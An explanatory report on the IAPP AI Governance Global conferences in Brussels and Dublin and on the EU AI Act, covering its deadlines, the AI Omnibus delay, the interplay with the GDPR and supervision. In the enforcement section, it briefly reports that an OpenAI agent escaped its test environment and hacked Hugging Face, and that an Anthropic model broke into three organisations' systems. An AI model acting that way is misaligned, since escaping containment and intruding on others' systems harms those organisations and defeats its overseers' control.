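# The IAPP AI Governance Global conferences in Europe and the EU AI Act, 2024 to 2026

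## What are the European AI Governance Global conferences, and what does the AI Act require when?

AI Governance Global (AIGG) is a conference series run by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership and certification body, for people who manage AI compliance and risk inside organisations. Three editions have taken place in Europe, in Brussels in June 2024 and in Dublin in May 2025 and June 2026. Much of what they covered comes from the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which sets duties for AI systems and models according to risk. The Act had not yet been formally signed when the first edition opened. A few weeks after the third, the EU postponed the Act's heaviest duties, six days before the first companies would have had to meet them.

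### From privacy to AI governance

The IAPP was founded in 2000 and dealt only with privacy for most of its history. Grant Thornton's *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals)*, written when the association had just over 45,000 members, still describes its mission as defining, supporting and improving the privacy profession. The association grew with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since May 2018. Forvis Mazars, a consulting firm that attended the 2025 conference and hosted a reception around it, reports in *Key takeaways from IAPP AI Governance Global Europe 2025* that many data protection officers working under that law hold several IAPP certificates. The IAPP now says its community has more than 100,000 professionals, with members in 155 countries, and names AI governance alongside privacy as its field.

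The IAPP entered AI governance in 2023 with an AI Governance Center and a training course. On 5 March 2024, the IAPP (2024) launched the exam for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate. Its president, Trevor Hughes, had cited a shortage of people to justify the scheme, telling the IAPP's own news service that the world needed "tens of thousands of professionals" for this work. AIGP training followed the Brussels conference, and in 2026 the IAPP offered the exam at a discount on the last day of the Dublin conference.

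The IAPP calls itself policy-neutral, by which it means that it does not lobby or advocate for any policy position. For the 2026 conference, it added that it saw a responsibility to present "a broad spectrum of voices and perspectives". These commitments do not make it a disinterested source on its own events, and most accounts of the three editions come from the IAPP or from people who took part.

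### The three editions

The series began in the United States. *Takeaways from the IAPP AI Governance Global Conference* (Castic and Ruehr) treats the 2023 Boston conference as the first, and The Boston Calendar listed it for 31 October to 3 November. *In Case You Missed It* (Marathe, 2023) reported that it was full at 1,200 people, many of them lawyers, technologists and policy advisers.

The Brussels conference followed seven months later. The IAPP advertised it as "a new event" for business leaders and for technology and privacy staff, with conference sessions on 4 and 5 June 2024 followed by two days of AIGP training. It followed the association's usual format of keynotes and breakout sessions on narrower subjects. The IAPP counted over 600 attendees.

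This first European edition was called AI Governance Global 2024, without "Europe" in the name. The word appears in IAPP's *Take the lead on European AI Governance* (2025), the official page for the first Dublin edition. It was useful that year because the IAPP took the series back to Boston in September 2025 as AI Governance Global North America. The Brussels edition is also easy to confuse with the IAPP's November data protection congress in the same city, which ran on 20 and 21 November in 2024 with its own training and workshops.

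In 2025 the conference moved to the Convention Centre Dublin, in a docklands district where many technology companies have their European headquarters. Training ran on 12 and 13 May, followed by the conference on 14 and 15 May. Forvis Mazars put attendance at nearly 700.

The 2026 edition was held in the same city and added a day of workshops. Training ran on 1 and 2 June, workshops on 2 June, and the conference on 3 and 4 June. Afterwards, the IAPP wrote only of "hundreds" of professionals. The European Commission's *IAPP AI Governance Global Europe 2026*, a notice on a Commission web platform, gives "more than 700", but that figure was promotional, not a count of attendees. Attendance rose somewhat between 2024 and 2025, but the public figures do not show whether it rose again in 2026.

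The last edition also carried a G7 label. France held the presidency of the G7 group of large economies in 2026 and introduced a scheme for recognising outside events. According to Focus 2030's *G7 France 2026*, NGOs, think tanks, local authorities and businesses could apply through a dedicated platform and had to accept an ethical charter. In return, they could use the presidency's logo and received some publicity. The French foreign ministry and the secretariat of the French presidency awarded the label. 4EU+, an alliance of eight universities, received one for its annual meeting. The IAPP accurately describes its event as "an official G7-labeled conference". RegHorizon, the firm of one of the speakers, calls it "an official G7 conference" in *Dialogue as infrastructure*, which is an overstatement because the G7 governments did not convene the event.

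In 2027 the IAPP will move AIGG Europe to London and hold it together with its British conference, the UK Intensive, at the Hilton London Metropole. The IAPP has also announced a conference in Vancouver in September 2027 that will combine the North American edition with another event, so the London move looks like part of a wider consolidation. The move takes the European edition outside the EU, to a country where the AI Act is not domestic law, although British companies that sell AI systems in the EU still have to comply with it.

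### What the Act requires, and of whom

The European Commission divides AI systems under the Act into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases.

Most of the compliance work concerns high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk by two routes, which have different start dates. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing creditworthiness and examining visa applications. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under this second route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The provider, who develops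 the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, use good-quality data, keep logs, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has lighter duties of oversight and monitoring.

Below this are systems subject only to transparency rules. People must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable as artificial. Everything else, such as spam filters and video games, is minimal risk and has no specific rules. Providers and deployers at all these levels have a general duty to promote AI literacy among their staff.

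General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, have separate rules. Their providers must be transparent about the model and its training data and must respect copyright. If a model is capable or widespread enough to pose systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Act called for the code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

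Supervision follows a similar split. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises GPAI models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office also supervises AI systems when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the GPAI model it is built on, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. There are several exceptions, such as systems used in law enforcement, border control and the courts, which stay with national authorities. A bank or hospital that only uses another company's chatbot also stays under national supervision. Many organisations that would send someone to an AIGG conference are in this position.

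National supervision has started slowly. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Almost a year later, FPF found completed notifications of a national contact point from only five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania). Three more were awaiting final national decisions.

### The AI Omnibus and the new timetable

Legislators changed the Act because of the missing authorities and because the technical standards, which would translate the high-risk duties into steps an engineer can follow, were late. They gave both reasons in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), formally the Digital Omnibus on AI and here called the AI Omnibus.

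The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 with a conditional delay. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026), a law firm's briefing, talks failed on 28 April 2026 and negotiators then replaced the condition with fixed dates. Gibson Dunn dates the agreement to 6 May, while the Commission and the IAPP's researcher Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, date it to 7 May. The deal was not yet law when the third conference opened on 3 June, so 2 August 2026 was still the legal deadline for Annex III systems. Gibson Dunn had warned clients a week before the conference that the new dates would bind only after publication in the Official Journal.

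The Omnibus gives Annex III systems 16 more months and Annex I systems 12. The delay also exempts more systems, because the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before their start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in the autumn of 2027 is now exempt unless such a change is made, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the first day. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

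Other amendments change what the Act requires. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The amendments also prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This prohibition extends to general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Machinery moves largely out of the Act and into its own sectoral law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, also lists lighter paperwork for companies with fewer than 750 employees and wider permission to process sensitive personal data to detect bias.

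The table lists the main legal dates and the three conferences in chronological order. The legal dates come from the Omnibus text and the Commission's timeline, except for the final entry, which comes from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Date | Event or duty |
|---|---|
| **4–5 June 2024** | **AI Governance Global, Brussels** |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the AI Act |
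| 12 July 2024 | Publication in the Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions and the AI literacy duty apply |
| **14–15 May 2025** | **AIGG Europe, Dublin** |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models apply |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council agree on the Omnibus |
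| **3–4 June 2026** | **AIGG Europe, Dublin** |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication of the Omnibus, in force from 27 July |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act, including most transparency duties; AI Office gains enforcement powers over GPAI models. *Original date for Annex III high-risk systems* |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibition on AI-generated abuse material and non-consensual intimate images applies; generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 must mark their output |
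| 2 August 2027 | GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply. *Original date for Annex I high-risk systems* |
| **2 December 2027** | **New date for Annex III high-risk systems** |
| **2 August 2028** | **New date for Annex I high-risk systems** |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, whatever their age |
| 31 December 2030 | AI components of certain large EU information systems must comply |

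### Enforcement in December 2026

In early December 2026 the duties for high-risk systems are still a year away, so no authority can yet penalise a company for breaching them. Enforcement is furthest along for GPAI models. Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand technical documentation, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines.

It used the first of these powers within about ten weeks. On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, announced in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and how model use is monitored. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and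 an Anthropic model had broken into the systems of three other organisations. According to Euronews, the AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the papers the two companies had volunteered were not enough.

The Act's coverage of these incidents is disputed. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over testing before release. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the opposing view of people familiar with the matter, that the companies may have failed in their duty to assess risk during internal research. A formal investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing such investigations and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had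 sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

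## How did the conference sessions follow the Act's timetable?

The three conferences fell at very different points in the Act's timetable. The table shows the legal position at each one for an employer that uses an AI tool to sort job applications. The tool is high-risk under Annex III, and the employer is its deployer. Speakers did not necessarily describe the position this way.

| Edition | Duties already in force | Next duties due | High-risk deadline for the recruitment tool |
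|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels, 4–5 June 2024 | None | Prohibitions and AI literacy, six months after entry into force | Two years after entry into force, so mid-2026 |
| Dublin, 14–15 May 2025 | First eight prohibitions; AI literacy | GPAI model duties, 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Dublin, 3–4 June 2026 | As in 2025, plus GPAI model duties | Most transparency duties and the AI Office's powers over GPAI models, 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 in law; 2 December 2027 agreed but not yet law |

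In June 2024 the EU had not published the Act, and its deadlines depended on the publication date. By May 2025 the employer had a fixed deadline a little under fifteen months away. When the third conference opened, that deadline was 60 days away and still binding, although Parliament and Council had agreed four weeks earlier to postpone it. In a client briefing on 29 July, after the postponement had become law, Orrick listed the new deadlines first among eight changes to prioritise.

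So in June 2026 the employer had to decide whether to keep preparing for a deadline that would probably disappear. Some of its other duties did not depend on the Omnibus. The GDPR already covered the applicants' data, and the AI literacy duty had applied since February 2025.

The evidence on the sessions is uneven. For 2026 it includes the IAPP's session descriptions, two sets of slides and a moderator's account. For 2025 it consists of a list of roundtable topics and accounts from two firms that attended. For Brussels in 2024, only the legal position is available for comparison. Nobody yet had a duty under the Act, so any session on it could only have been about preparation.

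### Dublin 2025: AI literacy and a missing code

The IAPP promoted its first Dublin edition around the Act, offering expert views on the law's repercussions and "practical applications to ensure compliance". The topics for the roundtable lunch on 14 May were broader. The IAPP's *Networking+* (2025) lists nine, none with the AI Act in its title. The closest were the legal challenges facing Chinese AI companies in the EU and contract terms for buying AI. Others included legal education, privacy engineering and balancing speed to market with responsible AI. This was one lunch with limited seats, and participants discussing contract terms may well have spent much of their time on the Act.

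The 2025 programme matched the timetable most clearly on AI literacy, which had become a legal duty three months earlier. Forvis Mazars listed it among five takeaways and noted that no regulatory standard yet existed for complying with it. A commissioner from Ireland's data protection authority suggested that companies add AI training to their existing cybersecurity and GDPR courses.

Many speakers, including regulators, gave similar advice about the rest of AI governance. They suggested using data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) throughout an AI system's life. A DPIA is a written analysis of the risks to people, which the GDPR requires before an organisation starts high-risk processing of personal data. The GDPR's record of processing activities, an inventory of what an organisation does with personal data, could also help organisations track their AI systems. Forvis Mazars thought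 this especially useful for smaller companies, which would struggle to pay for a separate governance structure. It also reported that monitoring AI systems after deployment remained difficult, though companies could adapt existing logs and access controls.

The other account, EDPO's *IAPP Dublin AI Governance Global 2025* (2025), gives more space to duties that were still over a year away. It lists the Act's risk tiers and its requirements for transparency, oversight and documentation, especially in high-risk uses. EDPO ends the post by offering its paid service representing non-EU providers under the Act, so it had a commercial reason to stress the Act's impact. Neither firm mentions the prohibitions, which had taken effect at the same time as the literacy duty.

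Neither firm mentions the Code of Practice either, although the conference opened 12 days after the Code's target date and closed eight weeks before the Commission published it. Providers of GPAI models were then less than three months from their first duties and still had no finished code. Staff from two such providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were among the speakers. It remains unclear how the sessions dealt with the delay. Both firms' posts were short and written for clients, so the omission is weak evidence that nobody raised it.

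### Dublin 2026: a workshop and a panel on the Code of Practice

The second Dublin edition devoted more time to the Act. On the afternoon before the main conference, Eduardo Ustaran of the law firm Hogan Lovells and Kate Colleary of Pembroke Privacy led a three-and-a-half-hour workshop. The IAPP's *EU AI Act Comprehensive* (2026) lists the workshop as intermediate level, with an additional fee, but does not outline its content. The main programme included panels on the Code of Practice, the GDPR and the AI Omnibus.

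The Code of Practice panel took place on the first morning. Its speakers were Laura De Boel, a partner at Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that sponsored the session, and Brendan Selby, a privacy lawyer at Google. According to the IAPP's *From Principles to Practice* (2026), they would explain how the code turns the Act's broad principles into operational expectations for developing, deploying and governing models. They would also cover how the code affects the providers' customers, who probably made up far more of the audience than the providers did.

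One of the code's commitments gives an idea of what this involves. Commitment 8 deals with who inside the company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and it contains three measures:

- Measure 8.1 requires the provider to define and assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The provider must describe the arrangement in its Safety and Security Framework.
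- Measure 8.2 requires it to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture.

Even this level of detail left questions open, and in October 2026 the European Commission published a separate report on how to interpret the commitment. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1, on the grounds that it most needs clarification. The report examines the measure's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. A company that attended the June panel to learn exactly whom to appoint would have waited almost five months for that checklist.

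The panel was also meant to discuss how the AI Office might enforce the rules. The topic was timely because GPAI duties had applied for ten months and the AI Office would gain its enforcement powers in 60 days. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had followed its first requests for information by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.

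Uuk's newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also describes an open letter from three civil society groups. The groups objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. Commitment 8 has the same weakness. A provider can describe a sensible division of responsibilities in its framework, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the people named have any real influence.

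### The AI Act and the GDPR

The best-documented session of the three was on the second morning. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, spoke with Stephan Geering, the privacy and AI compliance officer of the education technology company Blackboard. Isabelle Roccia, who runs the IAPP's European work, moderated the session and later wrote about it in the association's newsletter.

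*AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a slide deck by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, begins by classifying the AI Act as product safety regulation and the GDPR as fundamental rights regulation. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, makes the same distinction, adding that the AI Act builds a concern for individual rights into the duties it places on organisations. Both laws apply beyond the EU's borders and take account of risk, though the slides describe the GDPR as only "partially" risk-based. The AI Act applies without prejudice to the GDPR, so an employer cannot excuse a GDPR breach by showing that its recruitment tool complies with the AI Act.

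The slides list several principles that the laws share, including transparency, accountability and accuracy, and then three points of tension. A recruitment tool runs into all of them:

- **Data minimisation against the need for data.** The GDPR allows an organisation to use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. A developer will usually want as many past applications as possible to train and test the tool, and the AI Act itself demands good-quality data.
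- **Purpose limitation against reuse.** People send in a CV to get a job. Using it later to train software is a different purpose and needs its own justification.
- **Individual rights against system-level governance.** An applicant can use the GDPR to ask for a copy of her data or to object to its use. The provider's duties under the AI Act, such as keeping logs and documentation, apply to the system as a whole and do not depend on any one applicant.

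The AI Act and the GDPR come closest on transparency, but it serves a different purpose in each. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia (2026) reports that Pažereckaitė said meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements can help an organisation meet some of the GDPR's accountability requirements. Geering replied that under the GDPR people should be informed so that they can exercise their rights, while transparency about AI can help build trust in the technology.

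#### Two impact assessments

Certain deployers of Annex III systems must complete the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start using the system. The speakers described the FRIA as tied to specific cases and the GDPR's DPIA as more general. Pažereckaitė said that an organisation that needs a FRIA most likely needs a DPIA too, but that the reverse is not necessarily true. The FRIA duty falls mainly on public bodies and on private companies that provide public services, so an ordinary company with a recruitment tool would usually need only the DPIA, while a city council using the same tool would probably need both.

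Roccia reported that regulators might let organisations cover both assessments in one document. The Commission has since drafted a template for the FRIA, which may limit how freely they can combine the two. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, deployers will have to use the final version and notify their market surveillance authority of the results. A combined document would therefore have to follow the Commission's questions. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the FRIA duty starts on 2 December 2027, along with the other duties for Annex III systems.

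#### Sensitive data and bias

The hardest conflict on the slides concerns sensitive data. Testing whether a recruitment tool rejects more applicants from an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants belong to that minority. The GDPR treats ethnic origin as a special category of data, which organisations may process only under strict conditions. An employer that complies by never collecting this data may be unable to tell whether its tool discriminates.

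The AI Omnibus widens the exception for this kind of test. According to Pažereckaitė and colleagues' summary of the agreed text, both providers and deployers may process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. The exception covers AI models and systems whether or not they are high-risk. According to Roccia, Pažereckaitė's position was that the EDPB is bound by the GDPR but recognises why bias detection matters. Geering thought "the balance isn't quite right yet", but Roccia does not report whether he found the new exception too narrow or too broad.

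The slides also covered a separate proposal, the wider Digital Omnibus, which would change the GDPR. It would let AI developers rely on legitimate interests to process personal data if they add safeguards and give people an unconditional right to opt out. It would also allow some "residual" sensitive data to remain in AI development and make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. These changes would relieve much of the pressure on the developer of a recruitment tool, but Fazlioglu still listed the proposal as pending in late October 2026.

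### What became of the joint guidelines?

Much of the session was about guidelines that the EDPB and the Commission were drafting together on how the two laws interact. According to the slides, the guidelines originated in a December 2024 statement in which the EDPB asked for clarity on the subject. They were to cover transparency, risk assessment, accountability, responsibility along the supply chain, bias detection and decisions made with AI. Pažereckaitė described them as general but practical, with concrete examples.

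The expected date for the joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act had already slipped. The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* confirmed in October 2025 that work with the AI Office was under way. A month later, Andrews reported in *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* (2025) that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, expected the guidelines by early 2026. By January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS were promising them only for "later this year". In March, a Commission official said that the guidelines would not wait for the legislative amendments and that a draft would go out for consultation in the coming months, Bertuzzi reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (2026).

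The slides at the Dublin session in June still listed as open questions whether there would be a public consultation and whether regulators would approve the guidelines before legislators finished the two omnibus laws. Roccia wrote shortly afterwards that a draft could come soon and a final version could come by the end of the year.

As of early December 2026, no draft of the AI Act guidelines appears to have been published. In September, the EDPB adopted final guidelines on how the GDPR interacts with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but its announcement does not mention the AI Act. Pliauškaitė's roundup of November's developments, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, does not mention the AI Act guidelines either. The AI Omnibus has been law since July, so at least one of the two amending laws seems to have come before the guidelines. The guidelines also look unlikely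 to be adopted by the end of the year, because they would presumably go through a public consultation first, as the Digital Services Act guidelines did.

### The AI Omnibus panel

The panel on the AI Omnibus was in the last breakout slot of the conference. The IAPP had evidently kept the panel's description up to date, since *AI Act Omnibus* (2026) refers to the provisional agreement of 7 May, the later high-risk deadlines and the new rules on AI-generated intimate content. The advance description in the IAPP's *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* (2026) still presented the Omnibus as under negotiation, although the slides for that session were current.

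The panel aimed to explain what had changed, what had stayed the same and what organisations should do immediately. The panellists were Ashley Casovan, who heads the IAPP's AI Governance Center; Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry and a member of the Irish government's AI Advisory Council; and Anita Prinzie, who co-leads work on a European standard for logging in AI systems. Late standards were one of the official reasons for the delay. The programme lists the logging standard as prEN 18229-1, and the prefix marks a draft, so companies still had no finished European standard for logging to follow 60 days before the original deadline.

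After the Omnibus deal, the IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* urged members to prepare for Article 50, which contains the Act's transparency duties. The Omnibus had not postponed these duties for generative AI systems launched on or after 2 August 2026. The developer of a new chatbot therefore needed to prepare quickly, although an employer could reasonably expect more time for its recruitment tool.

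### Sessions on other subjects

The 2026 conference covered much besides the Act. Its agenda has two general sessions and seven time slots for breakout sessions across the two days. The IAPP promoted a keynote by the journalist Mark Little on technology, media and democracy, and a panel on anticipating shifts in AI policy.

Some sessions dealt with related laws. In *Pseudonymity and AI*, Doyle, Balek and colleagues discussed how companies can develop AI with data from which they have removed or masked people's identities. Their slides mostly cover data protection law and engineering. According to one slide, the Council had deleted from the Digital Omnibus a narrower definition of personal data, which the GDPR panel's slides still listed among the Commission's proposals. The pseudonymity speakers suggested that, without the narrower definition, companies should concentrate on making it too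 expensive to identify anyone from the data. They expected this to be particularly difficult for AI agents, which need data on a user's calendar, emails and habits to work.

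## What did EU officials, lawmakers and regulators tell the audience?

Public officials at the conferences spoke repeatedly about who should supervise AI and whether the Act helps or holds back European companies. Most of their remarks survive only in short articles by the IAPP's own staff, which quote a few sentences from each speech.

### The 2024 criticism of divided supervision

Leonardo Cervera-Navas, secretary general of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), told the Brussels conference in June 2024 that governance was one of the Act's weakest points. According to Andrews (2024) in *AIGG 2024*, he attributed this to legislators wanting to be inclusive and give member states a role in regulating AI. He thought the AI Office would at least let the Commission speak with one voice. He also wanted cooperation that went "beyond nice words and intentions" and had clear mechanisms.

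The Act let each member state choose its own authorities. Cervera-Navas expected some to choose their data protection authority, which already had relevant knowledge, but he argued that data protection and AI supervision were separate duties. He called data protection authorities "kind of constitutional bodies" because they uphold fundamental rights. AI supervision is closer to market surveillance, which means checking that products on sale are safe and legal. The EDPS enforces both data protection law and the AI Act within the EU institutions, and he spoke of "our role as AI authorities", so he seems to have wanted the duties kept apart even where one office performs both.

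The two foreign officials on his panel also came from countries where several agencies share the work. Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, described a White House executive order under which many federal agencies were writing guidance and hiring AI officers. She wanted agencies involved only where they had the right skills, and she wanted governments to pool their safety work because there was a large gap between what companies spent on developing AI and what they spent on making it safe. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, seven months after the panel.

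Kate Jones ran the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which British regulators coordinate their work on digital services. She said some people approach AI governance through ethics and human rights and others through economics. More than 50 countries had published national strategies, but she said "the groundwork still isn't settled". At financial technology events, she met people who knew little about data protection. She said companies needed to connect this work internally, and she was not sure they were doing so yet.

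Roccia reported that practitioners in Dublin a year later also found the number of supervisory authorities to be one of their biggest difficulties with the Act, along with the lack of practical guidance, although its staggered timetable had helped. Niamh Smyth, the Irish minister of state responsible for AI, opened that conference. She argued that AI would not spread widely without public trust, which required safeguards, and said that Ireland was considering a central supervisory authority.

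### What Ireland set up

Ireland created a central body but left most supervision with existing regulators. Its president signed the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 on 21 July, 12 days before the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The Irish law set up a separate AI Office of Ireland, or Oifig IS na hÉireann. According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), the Irish office will be the single point of contact for the EU AI Act, develop a consistent approach to applying it and give other regulators access to technical expertise. It must also promote AI innovation and adoption.

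The department calls this a distributed model and says it draws on the experience of existing regulators. In May 2026, Jean Carberry, a senior department official, counted 13 competent authorities, four notifying authorities and nine fundamental-rights bodies, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'* (2026). By August, The Irish Times (2026) reported 15 competent authorities.

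Ireland's market surveillance authorities can inspect and fine companies, issue formal notices and seize products. None of the tasks that the law firm McCann FitzGerald lists for the new office in *AI Act Round-Up* (2026) involves inspecting or fining a company, so the firm goes too far for now in calling the office the effective "AI regulator" of Ireland. That description may become more accurate. *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Matheson, reports that the government intended to make the office a market surveillance authority as well, and expected a second law in the autumn to deal with the AI Omnibus.

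Smyth had also told the 2025 audience that the government needed independent advice. The AI Office of Ireland is legally independent, and its seven-member board includes two former members of the government's AI Advisory Council. Another board member, Michelle Kearney, works for the department and led the office's creation, according to the announcement *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026).

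The distributed model could save banks from doing the same work twice. Trevor Fitzpatrick of Ireland's central bank said at the same event as Carberry that European financial supervisors were checking where existing rules, such as those on cybersecurity, might already satisfy the AI Act. A new regulator would have to learn the financial rules before it could do this. The drawback is that every authority needs people who understand AI. Dale Sunderland of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) told the event that the GDPR was still his authority's top priority and that it needed "both staff and technical expertise".

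### Data protection authorities as AI regulators

The two kinds of work are hard to keep apart at the DPC. The DPC is a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, a role that Sunderland said "breaks new ground" for it. But it had already dealt with 180 AI products and services over four years under the GDPR, often before they reached the market. Companies accepted most of its recommendations. When X did not, in a dispute over using personal data to train models, the DPC went to court. Its September 2026 report on this work, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, has chapters on transparency, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, which also matter in applying the AI Act.

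Barry Scannell, who spoke on the AI Omnibus panel in Dublin, went further at another Irish conference. According to ComplexDiscovery, he said there that the GDPR is the more pressing law for most organisations using AI, while the AI Act matters mainly for the largest general-purpose models. His point fits the recruitment tool, since a rejected applicant can already complain under the GDPR.

Regulators from three data protection authorities had an hour to discuss their experience on the first afternoon of the 2026 conference. They were Nacera Bekhat of the French authority, CNIL; Mairead O'Reilly of the UK Information Commissioner's Office; and Cian O'Brien, a deputy commissioner at the DPC. Karishma Brahmbhatt of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland moderated. According to the IAPP's *High Stakes, Real Takes* (2026), she would spin a virtual wheel with categories such as "Enforcement Action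 Autopsy" and "Crystal Ball Predictions", and the regulators would have to give "unfiltered responses" to whichever came up.

The topics were useful for a compliance manager and included what prompts an investigation, what regulators wish companies understood and where the national authorities disagree. The informal format may have encouraged the regulators to speak more freely, but no public record of their answers appears to exist. The IAPP's slides contain only the speakers' names, some of the categories and a poll asking the audience which song title matched their feelings about AI governance in their organisation.

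### Does the AI Omnibus answer the criticism?

The AI Omnibus moved some supervision from national authorities to the Commission. The original proposal, as published by the Council of the European Union, aimed to centralise oversight of "a large number of AI systems" in the AI Office. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the new powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The examples below are based on CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, which describes the final rules and their exceptions.

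| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Chatbot from the company that built the underlying model | AI Office |
| AI feature built into a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Recruitment tool that a software company built on another company's model | National authority |
| Medical device with an AI safety component | National authority |
| System that border guards use to assess travellers | National authority |

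This answers part of what Cervera-Navas said. A company such as OpenAI or Google no longer has to deal with 27 sets of authorities over a chatbot built on its own model. The AI Office has also used its powers quickly, while many member states were late to notify their contact points.

The change helps the people who complained in 2025 much less, because their organisations mostly remain under national supervision. They now also have to check which supervisor applies, since two recruitment tools with identical functions may have different supervisors if one developer trained its own model and the other licensed one. The exceptions for police, borders and courts cover areas that governments guard closely. The wish to give member states a role, which Cervera-Navas blamed for the weakness in 2024, therefore seems to have shaped the amended Act too.

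He also demanded that authorities cooperate effectively. The AI Omnibus moves some cases to Brussels, but that cannot make authorities work together. Ireland's coordinating office is closer to what he asked for, but it only started work in August and has no published record of resolving a disagreement between two regulators.

### McGrath's promises on consumer law

Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for democracy, justice and consumer protection, spoke in Dublin in May 2025, less than six months after taking office. He acknowledged that privacy and AI professionals had to follow the GDPR, the AI Act and a growing number of other digital laws, and he announced a further one. Andrews (2025), in *EU commissioner lays out suite of AI governance, consumer protection goals*, reports that he described "missing pieces of the puzzle" in consumer law, such as addictive design and dark patterns, which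 are interfaces that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make.

McGrath said that the Digital Fairness Act would come the following year, and the Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026. He promised that the Act would clarify the rules for using AI with consumers, "neither duplicate nor reopen" matters that existing laws had settled, and reduce burdens on business. Armangau (2025), in *EU Digital Fairness Act is for business as much as consumers*, reported that he had stressed the reduction in burdens to retailers in Brussels a month before the conference.

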